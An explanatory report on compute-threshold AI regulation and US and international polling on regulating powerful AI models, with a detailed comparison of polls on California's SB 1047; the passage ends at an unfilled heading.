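# Public support for regulating large-scale AI models, and whether it extends to rules based on computing power

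## What is a compute-based rule, and what would count as public will for one?

A compute-based rule is a law or regulation that uses computing power to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models, companies or machines it covers. The best-known kind identifies the largest models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union has such a rule in force, the United States had one from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on returning to office, and legislators have proposed many more. Supporters see computing power as a way to reach the few companies whose models might help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, while leaving smaller developers alone. Whether such rules are passed and enforced depends partly on how much voters and politicians want them.

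### Counting the computation

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts repeatedly as it processes text, images or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

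Developers can estimate the total before they start. The European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for the most common design of large language model in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26 FLOP.

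The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 25,000 of them would need about 94 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

There is less agreement about which computation to include in the total. The Commission counts all computation that adds to a model's capabilities, including computation used to generate artificial training data that the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments, and it accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the later adjustments known as fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation when they wrote, and many different companies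 fine-tune the same model. The choice matters only for models close to a legal threshold.

### What the rules do with the number

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is mainly used to pick out models whose risks may need closer assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be one of the most advanced, and so a possible source of "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not belong in this group. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can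 also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Other compute-based rules apply to machines and the people who rent or buy them:

- Cluster reporting obliges the owner of a large group of linked chips to tell the government about it. The trigger is usually capacity in FLOP per second, so the duty applies whether the owner trains models or only runs them.
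- Cloud customer checks borrow the "know your customer" duty from banking. A company that rents out computing power has to establish who its customers are and, in some proposals, report those who train very large models.
- Chip export controls keep advanced AI chips from buyers in particular countries.
- Caps set a ceiling on computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, describes proposals for a ceiling above which nobody could train or release a model, with narrow exceptions such as work by a multinational safety consortium. A cap can also be physical: Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss hardware limits on how many chips can work together.

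These rules differ greatly in what the public would be agreeing to. A company wrongly covered by a reporting threshold loses some staff time, but one wrongly covered by a cap loses the project, so someone can favour reporting without favouring a cap. Polls on either rule are also weak evidence about support for export controls, which many people favour because of rivalry with China.

### Why regulators use compute, and what is wrong with it

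A large part of the appeal of compute-based rules is that duties can start before a model is released, and even before it is trained, when precautions against theft are most useful. A regulator cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but its developer already knows roughly how much computation training will take, because it has had to budget for the chips. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the developer's data or methods, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

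Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. A threshold that high would not cover university groups or most start-ups. On enforcement, Sastry and colleagues note that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but AI chips are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, and large clusters of them are hard to hide because they use so much power.

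The main objection is that compute measures risk only indirectly. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk." Small models can also be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers set to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. It found tens of thousands in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons agents. No plausible threshold for general-purpose models would have covered the program.

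Training compute also doesn't capture everything that makes a large model capable. Fine-tuning, access to tools and longer computation during use can all add abilities that it misses. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, therefore treats thresholds as a useful pre-screen that cannot regulate what happens after training. Some critics question the link between compute and risk itself. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls it "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Companies may also game a fixed threshold through creative accounting or by moving work to a country with looser rules.

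How serious these objections are depends on what the rule requires of models above the threshold. They matter little if it requires notification and testing, because tests can identify harmless models that the threshold caught, and a regulator with the power to designate models can add some of the dangerous ones it missed. They are much more serious for a cap, which has no later stage at which to correct mistakes. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold or a better measure of risk.

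### Public will has several parts

A voter may want the government to test the most powerful models before release but not care whether officials pick those models by training compute, exam scores or number of users. That voter supports regulating large models but only indirectly supports a compute-based rule. To support the rule directly, people would have to understand roughly what it measures and still prefer it to the alternatives, or at least not mind it.

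Even for a single well-defined rule, "public will" covers four things that can vary independently. Direction is the balance of people for and against the rule. Intensity is how strongly they hold that view. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Willingness to make sacrifices is what they would give up to have the rule.

In an October 2026 survey for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 17% called it "extremely" bad, though that was far more than the 2% who called it "extremely" good. Campaigners can do more with that 17% than with the 40% who called AI bad but not extremely so.

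Salience is easy to overestimate, because people who rate one concern as important often rate most others the same way. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers, and that most also gave high ratings to the environment and the economy. We can tell from such answers that few people dismiss the issue, but not whether it would matter more to their vote than the price of groceries.

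Public acceptance of regulation's drawbacks is harder still to measure, partly because pollsters tend to describe drawbacks that fall on somebody else. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an American advocacy group that commissions surveys on AI policy, include a question on cybersecurity requirements for advanced models. The wording mentions critics who fear "costly compliance requirements" for AI companies and slower development. Support was 70% and opposition 14%, which is useful evidence that the argument about burdens on industry does not persuade most people. But a respondent who accepts burdens on AI companies has not agreed to higher prices, more public spending or a smaller lead over China. People's wishes may conflict on this last point, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans generally want to slow AI down, while most also think the United States must develop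 it faster than China does.

Public support is separate from support among politicians, who pass or veto bills and decide how much money a regulator gets. Politicians can adopt a technical threshold that hardly any voter has heard of, or resist a policy whose aim most voters share. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", yet President Trump has opposed slowing it down, citing competition with China. Votes, vetoes and public commitments show what officeholders are prepared to do, so they need to be considered alongside evidence about the public.

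### How to read a poll

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a random sample, they draw people by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For an opt-in panel, they recruit volunteers to take surveys online, which is faster and cheaper. Most people drawn for a random sample decline to take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 1,165 adults from a randomly recruited panel. About 25% of the households originally approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the members invited to this survey completed it, which gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

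Respondents never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight their answers. If young men make up 5% of a sample and 10% of the country, each young man's answers count double. AIPI weighted its June 2026 respondents by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and whether they had passed attention checks.

The margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw: in 95 of 100 samples taken the same way, the error from that source would be smaller than the margin. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the margin is

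1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Put into the formula, that number gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reports 4.2.

Weighting probably explains the gap. When some answers count much more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so the sampling error is larger. For CBS News polls, the pollster accounts for this by multiplying the sampling variance by 1 + CV², where CV measures how unevenly the weights are spread (CBS News, 2026). Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. In the May 2026 CBS survey, weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so some respondents counted fifty times as much as others. If weighting explains all of AIPI's gap, the design effect is about 1.8, and the 1,007 respondents provide as much information as a simple random sample of about 550. That is high, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a similar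 design effect of 1.67 for a summer survey of 1,320 adults, which raises its margin of error from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

A pollster may publish a smaller margin only because it left this step out. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a margin of 3 points for a weighted survey of 1,001 registered voters, almost exactly what the simple formula gives. The margin also applies to one percentage at a time. Voters in that survey preferred the Democrats to the Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, but the uncertainty in a lead is nearly twice that in a single share, so Fox News rightly declined to name a winner.

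Larger samples reduce a poll's margin of error, but slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 adults and had a margin of 1.6 points. Margins are larger for small groups within a sample. In a survey of 1,117 adults by AP-NORC (2026), the overall margin was 3.8 points, but the margin for the 219 independents was 8.7. Claims that independents differ from partisans on AI are often based on groups of about that size.

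None of these margins covers selection bias, the chance that the people who answered differ from the public in ways that affect the result. CBS News states that its figure excludes this bias. The risk is greatest for opt-in panels, which are not randomly drawn. Weighting can correct a shortage of older people or Republicans, but it cannot correct for a panel whose older Republicans spend more time online and know more about AI than older Republicans in general.

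## Do people want the most powerful AI models regulated?

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, and pollsters find this in both random samples and opt-in panels. Support is about as high for regulating the most powerful models specifically, but most surveys on this come from organisations with an interest in the answer.

### AI regulation in general

In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens from its randomly recruited panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% chose "too little" and 8% chose "too much". People who expected AI to harm the country were the most dissatisfied, but even among those who expected a "very positive" effect, 43% said the government had done too little.

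When Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, 68% said "too little" and 8% again said "too much". The increase in "too little" may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Because 1,241 people took part in both surveys, Annenberg could also measure how individuals changed their answers. This more sensitive comparison shows a rise of 3.4 points, with an interval that only just includes zero.

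Other pollsters asked how much regulation people want. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 48% said AI should be "much more regulated" and 27% said "somewhat more". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 59% preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

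Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters, randomly sampled from the national voter file, on May 15–18. It was "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation according to 40%, and "very" urgent according to 37%. Asked which should take priority in regulation, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% promoting innovation.

The latest results come from a survey of registered voters that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos finished on October 5. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. Among all voters, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

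Opinion looks much less decisive in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the university's institute for human-centred AI. It reports that 41% of Americans thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. In Annenberg's surveys, only 1% were unsure. The Stanford figures concern predictions about future rules, which are harder to make than judgments about the past. Even so, the large unsure share suggests that many people who ask for more regulation have no firm idea what it should contain.

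People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. In Fox News' May poll, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. In a December 2025 survey that let voters name only one regulator, they split almost evenly between the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Only about one in ten wanted no regulation.

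A majority in favor of "regulation" therefore includes people who would leave much of the regulating to the companies. A compute-based rule doesn't allow that, because a public body has to receive and check the developers' computing figures.

### Slower, but ahead of China

Few people want AI to move faster, according to an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28. Boston 25 News reports that 64% called the pace of development "too fast", 27% called it about right and 8% called it too slow.

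Somewhat fewer people support slowing AI development. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about a slowdown in a survey that ended on September 20, after leading AI companies had called for one. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Hardly anyone wants to stop development altogether, according to a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18. Most respondents in that survey expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

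When people have to choose between developing AI cautiously and staying ahead of other countries, they usually choose caution. In the September Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In the December Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten rated human control as a highly important goal for government policy on AI, while slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that rating.

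Americans can consistently want both caution and a lead over China, because they may believe that careful companies can still lead or that safer products will win in the end. But none of these questions included an estimate of how much a safety rule would reduce the American lead, so the 73% could shrink considerably if voters believed that a particular rule would let China overtake the United States.

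Rivalry with China can also increase support for controls. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 71% of likely voters prioritised keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage over giving developers the freedom to innovate, while 17% chose developers' freedom. AIPI also found 64% support for export controls on AI software and hardware, and 16% opposition. Support was higher among Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%).

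### Rules for the most powerful models

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked the most detailed questions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in its survey of June 10–11, 2026. AIPI is also an advocacy group, which said at its launch in 2023 that its core mission was to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and "is looking for regulation". It planned to use its findings to press lawmakers to act.

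The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) drew its respondents from opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) defends this method by citing a 2023 test in which AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This offers some reassurance about the panels, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both samples could share a bias that the test would miss. The test also couldn't detect problems with the wording of the questions, because YouGov used the same wording.

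These are the main results on oversight:

| Question | First option, or support | Second option, or oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation of developers | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation of developers | 63% | 17% | 19% |
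| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| A law requiring safety tests before release: support or oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A formal safety review before release: support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government national-security testing before release: support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% |

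The 78% is the least informative of these figures because of how the question described the options. It said mandatory standards would include safeguards against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, while no regulation would place all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Neither description mentioned possible drawbacks of the standards. AIPI's three support-or-oppose questions did include critics' arguments, such as slower innovation and too much government control, and support ranged from 59% to 71%. That range is a better guide to opinion on a real bill, whose opponents will make the same arguments.

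The ban would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. Its effect would be similar to that of a compute cap, although AIPI did not mention computing power. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards. So most of the 63% would rather have something milder, and it would be a mistake to read that figure as support for a cap.

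Support for a prohibition can easily look larger when voters are given no alternative or objection to consider. In the same survey, AIPI used this format to test an idea close to the ban, and 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

National-security testing is the least popular of the three single proposals and the closest to existing practice. AIPI told voters that the federal government was already working with AI companies to test their models. Among Democrats, 56% supported this testing, compared with 72% who supported a bill in Congress to require safety tests. Among Republicans, the figures were 65% and 72%. Democrats may have been reacting more to the Trump administration, which runs the existing programme, than to testing itself.

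Voters support safety standards for the most powerful AI models about as widely as two other AI protections, but fewer support them strongly. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July with the polling firm GBAO. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that 84% supported "safety standards for the most powerful AI models" and 58% supported them strongly, if both figures are shares of all voters. Help for victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content had 89% support, and safety standards for chatbots used by children had 83%. Strong support was 16 points higher for helping victims than for frontier model standards, and 12 points higher for the children's chatbot standards.

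Support may also fall when voters are asked about a bill's individual duties. In July the MassINC Polling Group asked Massachusetts voters about AI provisions then before the state senate that would set up a commission and require major developers to write safety frameworks. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reports that 75% strongly or somewhat supported the bill. Support averaged 56% across nine specific steps, which included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and paying up to $1 million for each violation. Some voters presumably like the idea of a law more than the duties it contains, and others may have had no view on the details. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sponsored the poll. It has long favoured stronger oversight than many of its competitors, so its sponsorship calls for the same caution as AIPI's advocacy.

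Few voters would leave AI regulation entirely to the federal government. In AIPI's survey, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules without that limit. Whittaker reports support for eliminating state laws that slow innovation as 15% in one passage and 37% in another, probably because the first figure counts only strong support and the second counts all support. The proposal was among the least popular in that survey.

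### Party, age and use of AI

Republicans support AI regulation less than Democrats do, but on most questions a majority of them still want it. The gap varies a lot. In Fox News's May poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public ahead of innovation. AIPI found a 5-point gap on the choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, and an 8-point gap on required review. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

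The subject of the question may explain part of this. Saying that the government has done too little criticises an administration that most Republicans support, while saying what companies should have to do does not. But the October Reuters/Ipsos question on stricter regulation also had a 19-point gap, so this can't be the whole explanation. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said the pace of AI was "too fast". YouGov (2026) found a much smaller difference, 71% against 66%, in the Economist's poll of May 29 to June 1.

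Democrats and Republicans are closer on moderate rules than on drastic ones. In AIPI's survey, 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans preferred the temporary ban to no regulation. AIPI calls the survey's partisan differences negligible and reports the widest as 11 points, on export controls, but its published results include wider ones, such as this 17-point gap.

Figures for independents depend on how pollsters classify respondents. Annenberg first reported that 72% of independents in its spring survey thought the government had done too little. In August, after reclassifying some respondents, it revised the figure to 61%.

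Age differences are even less consistent. In a May Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called federal action on AI urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. AIPI found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of the oldest group. Only half of the youngest group preferred required review to voluntary review. But young adults were more pessimistic in Annenberg's summer survey, where 47% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In the same survey, 74% of the younger group and 70% of the older group said the government had done too little. AP-NORC also found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60.

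Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because the youngest groups are small (213 people in Annenberg's case). Young people may also be gloomy about AI without trusting the government to handle it. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that young people want either more or less regulation than older people.

How often people use AI affects their opinion of the technology more than their opinion of regulation. Whittaker reports that 55% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 31% of all voters. But only 3% of daily users said no regulation was needed, compared with 5% of occasional users and 6% of non-users. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Support for regulation may decline a little if more people start to use AI every day, but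 these figures give no reason to expect it to collapse.

### Other countries

The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels for the study, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.28.

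A conjoint experiment followed. In this type of experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary proposals and vary their features at random, so that they can separate the effect of each feature from the others. Lundgren and Tallberg varied three features:

- the goal, which was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- the authors of the rules, who were either governments or technology firms
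- the level, which was either national or international

Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

A proposal's goal made about four times as much difference as either of its other features. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The two proposals in a pair had the same goal about 43% of the time, so the goal could not affect the choice in those pairs. Allowing for this, the 12-point difference implies that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the two goals competed directly. In the American poll by Fox News, a much larger majority, 80%, put the public ahead of innovation. Respondents in the experiment had other features to weigh, and some were not reading carefully, since about 39% failed a demanding attention check. The results were similar, and if anything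 slightly stronger, among those who passed.

| Country | Mean agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred goal | Preferred authors | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
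| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The high Chinese average should be treated with caution because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people use rating scales. The British and German results are easier to interpret because respondents there supported regulation in principle and also had some of the strongest preferences for safety when they had to choose.

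Political ideology made little difference to these choices. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety was about 8 points weaker than among people with none of these, although they supported government authority more. Lawmakers and senior officials tend to come from that group, so they may be less cautious than their voters.

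The study is only indirect evidence about frontier models, because its proposals concerned particular uses of AI. A person who wants safety rules for police software may have no opinion about rules for the developer of a general-purpose model. The study does suggest that people in other democracies share the American preference for safety over innovation. The European Union already uses a compute threshold in regulating AI, and a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, found that a median of 53% trusted it to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

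### What has changed since 2023

Majorities already supported regulation before the AI incidents of 2026. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for AIPI, which reported that 64% supported a policy of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for developers of advanced models, while 13% opposed it. In the same survey, 65% supported requiring proof that advanced models are safe before release, and 11% opposed this. On the most similar question in 2026, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. The two questions were worded too differently to show a trend.

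General concern about AI has not clearly grown either. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 62% of voters in AIPI's 2023 survey were more concerned than excited about AI, while 21% were more excited. In June 2026 the figures were 56% and 18%. Fear of catastrophe has also been steady. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk.

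Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before returning to 39% in 2026. Even when concern was lower, in August 2025, 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

The clearer change is that people feel more strongly about AI. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

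## How much does support depend on how the question is put?

A poll's wording can decide whether an AI law looks popular. In August 2024 the polling firm Bold Decision asked likely voters in California about SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. 28% supported it and 46% opposed it, according to Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. A month later the advocacy group AIPI polled Californians with questions it had written with a critic of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

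The bill would have required developers to write safety plans to prevent disasters, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who ignored them. It applied only to models above a threshold of computing power and training cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill is a good test of how wording affects support because groups on both sides polled on it within a few months.

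### Seven polls on one bill

Almost everyone who commissioned or promoted these polls had taken a side. The American Prospect reports that the California Chamber of Commerce circulated the Bold Decision result just before the legislature's final votes, at first without the full questions. Two of the bill's co-sponsors also paid for polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, an economic advocacy group, hired YouGov for a national survey and published the results as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

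AIPI also ran three polls without the critic. It announced the first in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and the second in *Poll*, and The American Prospect reported the third. In the table, net support is the share in favour minus the share against.

| Poll | Dates (2024) | Sample | What respondents learned about the bill | Support | Oppose | Net |
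|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a co-sponsor | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and "reasonable safeguards" against disasters; no objections | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability | 65% | 25% | +40 |
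| Rosenblatt of Bold Decision | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for startups and a possible loss of jobs; no mention of safety | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | August | California voters | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 70% | – | – |
| Economic Security Project Action, by YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same text as in May | 78% | 12% | +66 |
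| AIPI with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | +37 |

Net support hardly changed between July and early August, although AIPI's own three figures, 59%, 65% and 70%, look like growing support. Opposition rose almost as much as support in that period because fewer people said they were unsure.

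From the Bold Decision poll to the joint poll, net support swung by 55 points. To compare this with sampling error, let s be the share in favour, o the share against and n the number of respondents. For a simple random sample, the standard error of net support is

√((s + o − (s − o)²) / n)

That is about 2.7 points in each poll, so the 95% margin for the difference between them is about 7 points. If weighting had doubled the variance in both polls, the margin would be between 10 and 11 points. Sampling error therefore explains little of the swing.

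A real change of opinion is also an unlikely explanation. AIPI measured net support of +40 four days before Bold Decision started its interviews, and the joint poll found almost the same in September. Bustamante records that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, did amend it substantially in the meantime, on August 15, and among other things removed a planned Frontier Model Division that would have overseen developers. But most respondents probably knew only what the pollsters told them about the bill, and both the Bold Decision question and the joint poll's question mentioned a new state body.

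### Which phrases did the work

Bold Decision had given respondents reasons to oppose SB 1047 one question earlier. They read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large figure for a state with fewer than 20 million jobs in total. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies would leave and take jobs with them.

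Bold Decision did not tell respondents the bill's purpose or mention safety tests, cyberattacks or weapons. The reference to startups was also misleading, since the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training, as The American Prospect points out. The Chamber of Commerce replied that the question's language on penalties came from the bill.

Rosenblatt overstates his results when he writes that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs. Bold Decision supplied that concern, and none of the five questions in his memo asked voters whether they shared it.

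The co-sponsors' wording was one-sided in the other direction. YouGov's respondents read that an AI system might disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, and that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards", but they read nothing about costs or objections. David Binder Research had used almost the same wording in May with Californians from the voter file, whom it contacted by phone, text and email. YouGov surveyed people across the country from its online panel, yet the two polls found 77% and 78% support. Since such different samples gave such similar results, the wording probably mattered more than who was asked.

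No pollster changed one phrase at a time, so we can't measure the effect of each. But AIPI's full July results, in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), help narrow the possibilities. Voters supported the Frontier Model Division by 53% to 13% and liability for catastrophic harm by 70% to 9%, so a new agency and penalties are not unpopular in themselves.

Most respondents also supported the bill when a question included warnings about business. AIPI's main July question presented the supporters' case alongside opponents' objections that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small developers, and 59% still supported it. Bold Decision's question stated the burden on startups as a fact and left out the reason for imposing it. That omission probably reduced support more than any single phrase did.

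AIPI's July wording was also flawed, because it gave opponents a weak argument, that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering". For the joint poll, AIPI worked with Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. Their question said the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, calls the project an "adversarial collaboration". Net support was within 3 points of AIPI's two earlier results, so AIPI's main question was fairer than its mission might suggest. But Ball's involvement doesn't rule out bias in the online panels.

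His influence is easier to see in a follow-up question about which side's arguments voters agreed with more. Voters preferred the supporters' arguments by 57% to 16% in July and by 70% to 16% in early August. In the joint poll, where an opponent of the bill had helped to write his own side's arguments, the share agreeing with that side rose to 28%, against 54% for the supporters.

The lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%, when AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side. The bill's supporters included most of the state legislature, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. Its critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Among Democrats, 50% sided with supporters, compared with 61% when AIPI gave only the arguments. Among Republicans, the figures were 47% and 46%. The opposition of two well-known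 Democrats may have made other Democrats hesitate, while Musk's support may have reassured some Republicans.

The 54% and 48% show which side people agreed with after reading more. They don't directly measure support for the bill, because a voter can accept an opponent's argument without wanting a veto.

### Why answers move so easily

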